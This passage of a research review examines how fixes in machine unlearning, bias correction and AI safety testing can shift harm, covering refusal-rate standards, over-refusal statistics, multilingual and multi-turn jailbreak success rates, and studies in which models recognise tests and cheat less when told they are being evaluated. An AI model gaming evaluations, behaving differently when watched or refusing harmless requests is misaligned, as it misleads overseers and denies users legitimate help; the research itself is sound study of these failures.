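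They took the steady AUC as confirmation of the onion effect. The AUC is weaker evidence than the original experiment because it averages over all records, so a few hundred people could gain or lose protection without changing it much. Similarly, the attacker who exposed 150 people was right only 50.7% of the time overall.

In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) also found that unlearning left the retained data more exposed. They deleted some images and retrained the model in full. A standard attack identified 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as members of the training set before the deletion and 91% after it. On three other image collections, the figure rose by between 7 and 11 percentage points. The paper gives no false-positive rate for these results, so the attack may simply have labeled more images as members, whether or not they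 were in the training set.

Fu and colleagues' new attack is better evidence because they also tested it on images the developer had never used. It compares a model's answers before and after unlearning and sorts images into erased, retained and never used. In one test it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) suggests that comparing versions helps because unlearning tends to change a model's predictions less for images that remain in the training data than for images it never trained on. A small change therefore suggests that an image is still in the training data. The attacker must have queried both versions, and a developer that released an updated model after every batch of erasure requests would provide many pairs of versions to compare.

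### Deleting email addresses from a language model

Membership inference often fails on large language models, so Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested whether a model would print personal data. They inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed company's email, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. Each address appeared once. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses from the training data it produced.

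They deleted those addresses, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts. The new model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion, and different prompts might still have produced some. The first model had already been close to producing the newly exposed addresses, since it assigned them a higher probability than addresses that never appeared.

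Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. Retraining involves randomness that could have exposed new addresses by itself, so the team trained five more models without deleting anything. The models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than those five did.

Another experiment by Borkar and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. They trained ten models on between 10% and 100% of the addresses and compared them in pairs, counting only addresses that both models had trained on. In 41 of 45 pairs, the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the shared ones, more than seven times as many in the largest case. Adding some people's data therefore exposed other people's. This suggests that deleting many people's data might protect those who remain, which would be a diffusion of benefits. When generating text, the team took the most likely next word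 each time in the first experiment but chose at random among likely words in the second. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger after real erasure requests.

### Unlearning without retraining

All of these deletions were followed by retraining from scratch, which is too expensive to repeat on a large model after every request. Developers can instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, changing the weights to make the model less likely to produce the targeted text. Researchers typically score the result by checking how often the model still gives the erased information and how well it performs on everything else.

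A good score on an erasure test shows that the model has stopped giving the information when asked in the ways the test covers. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how later fine-tuning can revive privacy risks, cites several analyses that found that information could still be recovered after direct questions had largely stopped producing it. The paper calls such information "hidden", a term that describes only the model's behavior. When a model no longer answers a question, the information may be gone, intact or partly degraded.

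Unlearning can also remove too much. *PrivUn* (2026) tested it on personal data in language models, increasing the share of data to erase from 5% to 100%. As the share grew, the targeted data and related data became harder to recover at almost the same rate, but both remained highly recoverable under one type of attack. The effect on related data did not follow obvious connections, such as who knew whom, so a developer would struggle to predict it. Losing related personal data harms users who needed it but could also protect the people it describes, so this side effect is not always displacement.

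Average scores can hide failures for the people most at risk. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that approximate methods worked worse on records that the model had memorized strongly, particularly when the developer erased them together with ordinary ones. This is probably because these methods average their adjustments over a batch, which makes the adjustments too weak for the strongly memorized records.

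*SoK* (2026) examined images altered so that models would learn little from them. After a developer erased the altered images, membership inference, which tries to determine whether particular data was used in training, sometimes worked better on the unaltered originals. Scores based on the model's accuracy did not reveal this.

### Why a finished model cannot prove erasure

Better tests would find more of these failures, but Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that no test of the finished model can prove erasure. At each small step of training, the developer averages the adjustments calculated from a batch of records and changes the model's weights accordingly. Different batches can produce almost the same average, so a developer may be able to replace a batch containing a person's record with one that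 lacks it and get nearly the same step. If that is possible at every step, training with or without the record could produce the same weights.

An inspector who has only the weights therefore cannot prove whether the data was erased, though tests can still find evidence that erasure failed. If a model prints a private address that the developer claims to have erased, there is good reason to doubt the claim. But Thudi and colleagues concluded that erasure has to be defined by the procedure the developer followed, and that an auditor must check that procedure.

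Tests have practical limits too. In an example from Brännvall and colleagues, a test has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an auditor runs it on 1,000 training records, it would flag about one by chance, so two or three more flags would look unremarkable. The test could therefore miss a leak that affected several people, and it would reveal even less about the one person who asked for erasure. Once the developer has deleted the original training data, as good practice requires, nobody can repeat the comparison between models trained with and without that person's record.

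### What guarantees cost

Full retraining answers Thudi's objection if an auditor can verify that it happened, because the new training run never uses the erased record. A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With ten parts, deleting one record means retraining at most one model, although each model learns from less data. Neither method protects the people whose records remain in the training data. Carlini and colleagues still found the onion effect after retraining their models in full.

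Differential privacy addresses that problem by limiting how much any one record can affect the model. During training, the developer caps each record's contribution to a step and adds random noise. Formally, take any two datasets, D1 and D2, that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes, S. A training method M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D1) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D2) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stronger, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let S contain every model that would lead an attacker to flag the record as a member. If D1 includes the record and D2 does not, the formula becomes

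true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table applies this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, with δ set at 0.00001. The last column gives the accuracy that Hassanpour and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | No guaranteed limit | 92.3% |
| 8 | 29.8% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 72.1% |
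| 2 | 0.075% | 62.6% |
| 1 | 0.028% | 45.9% |

Guaranteeing a rate below the 0.6% that Carlini and colleagues observed after their deletions would require an ε of about 4, which would lower this model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. An ε of 8 lowers accuracy by 11 points but permits a rate of up to 29.8%, far above the 1.5% that the attack achieved on ordinary models.

That comparison makes differential privacy look somewhat worse than it is. The 1.5% is an average for one attack, while the limit holds for every record and every attack, including future ones. Actual exposure can also be well below the limit. In Hassanpour and colleagues' tests, an ε of 8 reduced the AUC from 0.65 to 0.53, close to random guessing. The accuracy figures are for small image classifiers, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a large language model would lose.

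The limit set by differential privacy holds for any dataset, so it still protects those who remain after other people leave, provided the developer retrains with the same safeguards. This makes differential privacy the most direct remedy for the onion effect, but it can shift harm in another way. On the biased version of CIFAR-10, training with an ε of 8 raised the bias score from 0.09 to 0.15 and reduced accuracy from about 86% to 65%. Despite these large losses in fairness and accuracy, measured privacy improved little, with the AUC falling only from 0.85 to 0.82.

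A model trained with differential privacy can still learn a little from every record, so differential privacy is also not the same as erasure. Brännvall and colleagues knew of no data protection authority that had set an acceptable ε, and they considered it an open legal question whether training with differential privacy could satisfy an erasure request. Some unlearning methods can also weaken its protection. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) tested three approximate methods on models trained with an ε of 2. All three increased the privacy risk of some retained records, and the risk for some records exceeded the limit that differential privacy was supposed to guarantee.

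## Laboratory experiments on removing bias from models

Researchers can study bias correction much as they study erasure. They measure a model's biases, correct one kind and measure again, including on groups and questions that the correction did not target. Several well-known studies lack the measurement from before the correction. They show that a corrected model is still biased in ways the usual test misses, but they can't show that the correction moved the bias there, because it may have been present all along.

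### A rule that balances race and sex separately

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Suppose 100 people from each of the four groups apply.

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
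| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Rate for both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for both race and sex, so the classifier passes the four-fifths rule on each. An auditor who compared the four combinations of race and sex would find a ratio of 0.

With two attributes, that check is quick. But three yes-or-no attributes produce eight combinations and 18 produce 262,144, so an auditor who adds attributes such as age, disability and religion soon has too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a standard machine learning problem that no known method solves quickly in every case. An auditor can still search for such subgroups with ordinary learning methods, which often work well in practice. Any unfairness this search finds is real, but it can miss badly treated subgroups.

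An auditor can't require equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group that it treats badly. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from the protected attributes, and they multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-point gap for 1% of people then counts the same as a 5-point gap for 10%, so a classifier can treat a small group very badly and still pass the audit.

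### Correcting for sex can widen the gap by race

The example shows that a balanced score can conceal discrimination, but not that balancing the score caused it, because we can't compare the results with those from before the balancing. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. They applied 11 correction methods to models that predict income, reoffending, loan default and use of health care. Each time, they corrected for one attribute, such as sex, and measured fairness on another, such as race, before and after the correction.

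One of the methods, reject option classification, changes only the model's least certain decisions. Among these, it gives more favorable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and more unfavorable ones to the advantaged group. If the developer corrects for sex, the uncertain cases tend to be non-white men and white women, since each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. The table starts from Chen and colleagues' illustrative approval rates and assumes that the four groups are equally large and that the correction moves 20 percentage points of approvals from non-white men to white women.

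| | Before | After correcting for sex |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 50% |
| Non-white men | 40% | 20% |
| White women | 30% | 50% |
| Non-white women | 20% | 20% |
| Gap between men and women | 20 points | 0 points |
| Gap between white and non-white people | 10 points | 30 points |

The gap by sex disappears and the gap by race grows by the same 20 points, so the displacement rate is 100%. Non-white women, who already had the lowest approval rate, gain nothing. An auditor who compared the best-treated and worst-treated of the four groups would find a 30-point gap both before and after the correction, and would rightly conclude that it had not helped.

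In the experiments, correcting for one attribute reduced fairness on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, but a correction that changed fairness on the other attribute at random would also reduce it about half the time. The stronger evidence is that the reduction was large in 29.1% of scenarios. Three of the 11 methods, including reject option classification, produced more than 60% of these large reductions. With another method, MAAT, which combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness, large reductions occurred in only 4.2% of scenarios.

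How much harm moves therefore depends heavily on the method, and also on whether the developer considers the second attribute. When Chen and colleagues applied MAAT to both attributes at once, the largest gap between subgroups shrank in 98.3% of scenarios. Across all the methods, correcting for two attributes reduced accuracy by 2.4%, compared with 2.1% for one.

An earlier experiment is some evidence against displacement. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) trained classifiers on four datasets and balanced their false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. Substantial unfairness between subgroups often remained. On three of the datasets, though, reducing unfairness on the separate attributes also reduced it between subgroups, which is a partial diffusion of benefits. Targeting the subgroups directly reduced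 it more. On the fourth dataset, which concerned students' grades, there was no consistent relationship.

Reducing bias against subgroups can make a classifier less accurate. On a dataset of US communities and their crime rates, Kearns and colleagues cut the worst gap, weighted by group size, from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a group making up a tenth of the population, that is equivalent to cutting a 26-point gap to less than 5 points. The classifier's error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

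### Gender bias in word representations

Bias can also remain within a group of people or words that a correction was meant to treat. An early demonstration involved word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Many language programs relied on them before today's language models. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its position along a line from "she" to "he" and developed corrections that moved words considered gender-neutral, such as "nurse", to the middle of that line.

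Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two such corrections. After correction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half biased toward male and half toward female. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict which half a word came from, and tested it on the other 4,000, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

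| Correction | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting finished embeddings | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Training new embeddings to isolate gender | 98.65% | 96.53% |

A hiring program that used the corrected embeddings could therefore still have learned to favor words associated with men. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the corrections mostly hide bias. Their figures show that the hidden part fell slightly in both cases, so the corrections did not move bias from one place to another, but they reduced it much less than their own metric suggested.

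### Dialect prejudice and explicit bias tests

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared language models' answers to direct questions about a group with the results of a less direct test. They adapted a linguistics technique in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The team gave 12 models texts in African American English or standardized American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one part of the study, the texts were 2,019 tweets and their translations into the other dialect, so each pair had the same meaning. One tweet began "I be so happy" and its translation began "I am so happy".

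When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives it associated with them most strongly were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The adjectives it associated most strongly with writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The team also had models decide hypothetical trials in which a statement by the defendant was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standardized English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standardized English. The dialect alone changed the outcome, but courts don't decide cases this way, so the percentages are weak evidence about real trials.

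Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people associate groups with particular words. They first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to answer, and a biased model might fall back on a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

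They then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each. In one example, GPT-4 had to assign "girl" or "boy" to 14 school subjects. It gave each label to seven subjects. Five of the seven for "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven for "boy" were sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts one:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

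A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the model assigned every word to the stereotypical group. Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Racial bias was strongest with the words "black" and "dark" and weaker with African names. The models also made biased decisions in a separate set of tasks. For example, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one.

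All eight models had already been trained with human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. Bai and colleagues did not test the models before that training, so their results cannot show whether it strengthened the associations, weakened them or left them unchanged. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey by Lin and Li (2025), found that research on reducing this kind of bias was still limited.

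### Tests from 2026

Newer studies have found similar patterns but share this limitation. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten models with downloadable weights 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured how likely each model was to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. Compared with standard American English statements of the same meaning, negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely for African American English, about 13% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin, and less likely for formal Nigerian English.

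These effects are small. When the researchers replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as whether someone liked red or blue, the scores still changed, and dialect changed them only modestly more. Nigerian Pidgin also made some positive adjectives more likely. In the tenant test, it raised the probability of "reliable" more than that of "unreliable", which looks more like a model processing unfamiliar text poorly than a consistent prejudice.

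A larger study, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked for bias in everyday tasks, most of which fall outside the hiring audits that cities such as New York require. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played invented people who differed in race, gender identity or politics and chose between two reasonable actions. Each group had 20 characters. In one scenario, only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did.

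The researchers found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They were searching for bias, so this number doesn't measure how common it is. They dropped scenarios with small differences, could rewrite a failed one up to three times, and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts, so some of the 506 could be flukes, though probably not most. When the team reran 306 scenarios on two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices were in the same order in more than 92% of cases on each.

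Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 US adults to pick which of two of these scenarios more urgently needed a bias review, and collected 8,010 choices. Two people shown the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some participants dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. One participant accepted that female characters would set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door, while another objected that the same result made women look fearful. Crowds can help auditors notice unexpected problems, but a vote could leave out the biases that people find most natural.

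Neither study tested a model before and after a correction. They found bias in places that ordinary tests don't cover but did not determine how it got there.

### Before and after training

OpenAI trained GPT-3 without human feedback and its successor, GPT-3.5, with it. Hofmann and colleagues compared the two models by rating the adjectives each associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

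| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open answers improved greatly, while the judgments based on dialect hardly changed. Hofmann and colleagues correctly wrote that human feedback can widen the gap between open and hidden prejudice, but it did so here by improving the open answers. A second measure, the strength of the dialect stereotypes, rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not statistically significant. The comparison was small and could have missed a modest increase, so it does not rule out displacement, but it fits better with a correction that did not affect the dialect prejudice.

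Such training could plausibly make bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research on reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. These reward models often rated texts in African American English lower and were about 4% less accurate on them. A language model trained to get high scores from such a reward model could become more prejudiced against the dialect, though the finding does not show that any model did.

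Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one type of bias in a model increased others. They ran 160 experiments on ten small models, each time trying to reduce bias about race, gender, religion or profession, and measured all four before and after. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, and the scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements.

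Chand and colleagues' result is hard to interpret because their score multiplies a measure of how sensible the model's answers are by a measure of how evenly it chooses between stereotypes and their opposites. A model that gets 90 out of 100 for sense and picks the stereotype 60% of the time scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If the correction damages the model so that its sense falls to 80, the score drops to 64 even though its preference for stereotypes is the same. Some corrections did reduce stereotyping on the target and increase it elsewhere, but others reduced both. The largest changes were in religion, for which the test had only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moved the stereotype rate by 1.3 points. The study shows that correcting one bias can affect others, but its 31.5% figure is not an estimate of how often bias moves.

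The clearest evidence of an increase comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differed only in alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe. In the explicit test, they asked the model whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons. In the implicit test, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with such words, as Bai and colleagues had done. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit test and 50% on the implicit one.

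| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Explicit bias fell by 41.5 points and implicit bias rose by 27.3 points. If a point on each test represented equal harm, which nobody has established, the displacement rate would be about 66% (27.3 divided by 41.5).

Whether this is racial bias depends on what "black" means in the prompts. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave the negative words to the Black names only 38.5% of the time, less often than an unbiased model would. When they made clear that the words referred to colors, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original test. The aligned model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colors. Sun and colleagues argue that an association counts as biased whenever someone could reasonably take it as racial,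 but an auditor who cared only about the treatment of Black people would probably give more weight to the results for names.

Their explanation is that alignment made the model less likely to recognize race in ambiguous prompts, so its safeguards did not activate. To test this, they trained the smaller, already aligned Llama 3 8B on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. When they adjusted only the model's earlier layers, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%, while the share of questions the model failed to answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Adjusting all the layers reduced explicit bias to 0.5%, but the model then left 16.8% of questions unanswered.

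## Safety tests that language models must pass

After Sun and colleagues retrained every layer of a language model to reduce its bias, the model left about one question in six unanswered. A test that counted only harmful answers would have missed this. China's national standard for generative AI sets one refusal rate for questions that a model must refuse and another for questions that it must answer.

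### China's two refusal rates

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a 2024 technical document. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes TC260-003 as the benchmark for the security assessment in China's interim rules on generative AI. A catalog entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists the new standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard's introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so providers may find it hard to ignore. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, was unsure how far China could enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

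The main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, including inciting subversion, discrimination and invasion of privacy. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and it must answer all others.

A reference appendix sets numerical limits for refusals. Assessors build two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first holds questions that the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of 17 risks. The second holds questions that it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health, with at least 20 on each. Assessors then draw at least 300 questions at random from each bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The table applies these limits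 to four imaginary models.

| Model | Refusals among 300 must-refuse questions | Refusals among 300 must-answer questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Refuses everything | 300 | 300 | Fails |
| Overcautious | 297 | 30 | Fails |
| Exactly at both limits | 285 | 15 | Passes |

Without the 5% cap, the model that refuses everything would score best of the four. The cap guards against moving harm from people whom dangerous answers could injure to people who ask ordinary questions.

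Both limits are averages, so harm can be concentrated in one subject. If a bank of 500 contains only 20 questions about health, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 4% and pass. Similarly, a model could answer every question about one of the 17 risks and still refuse about 96% of the must-refuse questions. A model can also pass by chance. If its true refusal rate on ordinary questions is 7%, it has about a one-in-ten chance of staying within the cap on a sample of 300.

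The main text also suggests that providers build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. This is sensible, but if the same questions later appear in the assessment, the provider is teaching to the test, as the contractors in Campbell's Texarkana example did. The appendix reduces this problem by requiring assessors to update the question banks at least once a month.

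What counts as harm is also a political choice. The list of risks includes "harming the national image", so a refusal that counts as a success under the standard could still harm someone who wanted to discuss a government failure.

### Thresholds that developers set

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has no equivalent of the 95% and 5% limits. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to testing their most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and they report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code is separate from the European standards for high-risk AI systems.

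Companies' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, work in a similar way. The company names the capabilities that worry it, sets the levels that call for stronger safeguards and runs most of the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has not tried to replace this arrangement with binding numbers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any plan to mandate requirements for developers, though it expresses the hope that best practice could later inform formal standards.

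A developer knows its model better than a standards committee does and can change a threshold as soon as a new danger appears. But it can also choose a test that leaves out the areas where its model does badly. A single company can't as easily change a national refusal rate in its own favor, but every company knows the target and can tune its models to meet it.

### Refusing harmless requests

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 older open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected more than seven million responses to four public sets of prompts, and two other language models classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts with many harmless requests that look risky.

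| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

If a regulator capped unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests at 5% each, only Qwen-2.5-7B would pass. If the cap applied only to unsafe answers, Falcon-3-7B and Llama-3-8B would also pass, though they refused about one in ten harmless requests. Airavata-7B refused four in ten harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones.

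Across all 21 models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers was −0.03, so the first rate did not help predict the second. This does not settle whether safety training moves harm instead of reducing it, because a skilled developer may keep both rates low and the audit did not test each model before and after that training.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several safety training methods on 500 harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. One method, R2D, achieved a high refusal rate on harmful requests but, as a result, often refused substantially more harmless ones. This moved some of the harm to people with ordinary questions.

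How much harm moves depends on the method, as it did with bias corrections. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals used in safety training into a stock phrase and an explanation of why the request is harmful. They found that the stock phrases led models to react to superficial cues, so a question about where to shoot a good photo could resemble one about shooting a person. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable.

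Even a small rise in the refusal rate can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. New training cuts unsafe answers to the harmful requests from 10% to 1% and raises refusals of the harmless ones from 1% to 3%. The service then gives 90 fewer unsafe answers and refuses 19,980 more harmless requests. The displacement rate is 100% if one unsafe answer does as much harm as 222 mistaken refusals. The rate is far lower if the unsafe answers would have helped someone build a weapon, and higher if they would have contained mild insults.

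Models may also refuse harmless prompts more often when they mention particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused a message expressing the writer's pride in being Jewish. A cap on the average refusal rate could miss this disparity for the same reason it could miss the 12 health questions.

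### Languages outside the test

Safety training once protected English speakers much better than speakers of languages with little training data. In late 2023, researchers who prompted GPT-4 in such languages got harmful answers in 79% of attempts, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026).

The gap between languages has largely closed in the leading companies' models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, using 81,900 prompt-response pairs in ten languages. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within one percentage point of the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

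Small open models lag behind on safety in languages other than English. In *A Translational Note*, Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With so few English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The experiment also relied on machine translation and automated safety labels, which are less reliable in some of these languages.

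Models that work with speech give unsafe responses more often in other languages than in English, even when those languages are widely spoken. *RedVox* (2026) found unsafe responses to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in other languages. Open models accounted for most of the difference, and one of them, Voxtral, gave unsafe responses to up to 28% of requests in Spanish and French.

An English-only test never covered this harm. A gap between languages at one point in time does not show that safety training in English made answers in Swahili worse. The gap has narrowed since 2023, which suggests that developers could reduce the harm once they paid attention to it. The Chinese standard requires each question bank to cover every language that a service supports, but the minimum of 500 questions applies to the whole bank, so a less common language might get only a few.

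### Unfamiliar attacks and long tasks

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers try. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski that repeated a single-question attack. In Swahili, this attack had produced unsafe responses from a 2023 model about 83% of the time. Developers had since largely blocked it, but attacks spread over a whole conversation in the same languages still produced harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

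A test of single questions would therefore have recorded a large improvement and missed most of the remaining risk. The weakness in conversations was probably there all along, but the test never covered it. Misuse could still move if people who fail with one kind of attack switch to another. Laboratory success rates cannot show how many people switch, because that depends on what real users try after a refusal.

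Tests of single answers also work poorly for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks. Each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence causes harm. OpenAI, describing its work on long-running models, reported that it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. It then turned the failures into tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.

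OpenAI's experience suggests that its earlier tests had not covered these failures, and gives no reason to think that safety training for chat caused them. It is also some evidence against Paz's claim that better metrics cannot solve the problem, since a wider test led to safer behavior. However, OpenAI was assessing its own work, and incidents show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

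### Models that recognize a test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it does elsewhere. Language models can often detect when they are being tested, and the ability is spreading. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

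*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models. Of these, 24 could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, although the best had an AUC of only 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing. Reframing harmful requests changed the models' behavior by a statistically significant amount in 21 of 140 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about seven. The other effects may be real, but a model can respond to a change of wording without inferring anything about whether it is being tested.

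In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran a more direct experiment, giving two of Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a notice that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The table shows how often each model cheated.

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
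|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An auditor whose tests included the notice would record an improvement of 46 percentage points from one version to the next, compared with 23 points without it. Cheating fell in both conditions, so the notice exaggerated a real improvement and no harm moved. The researcher called the result very tentative. It comes from one artificial task, and a model may suspect a test even when nobody mentions one.

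*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were linked to recognizing fake or suspicious material. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing tests had been improving its results, although suppressing the patterns could have changed its behavior in other ways.

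Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

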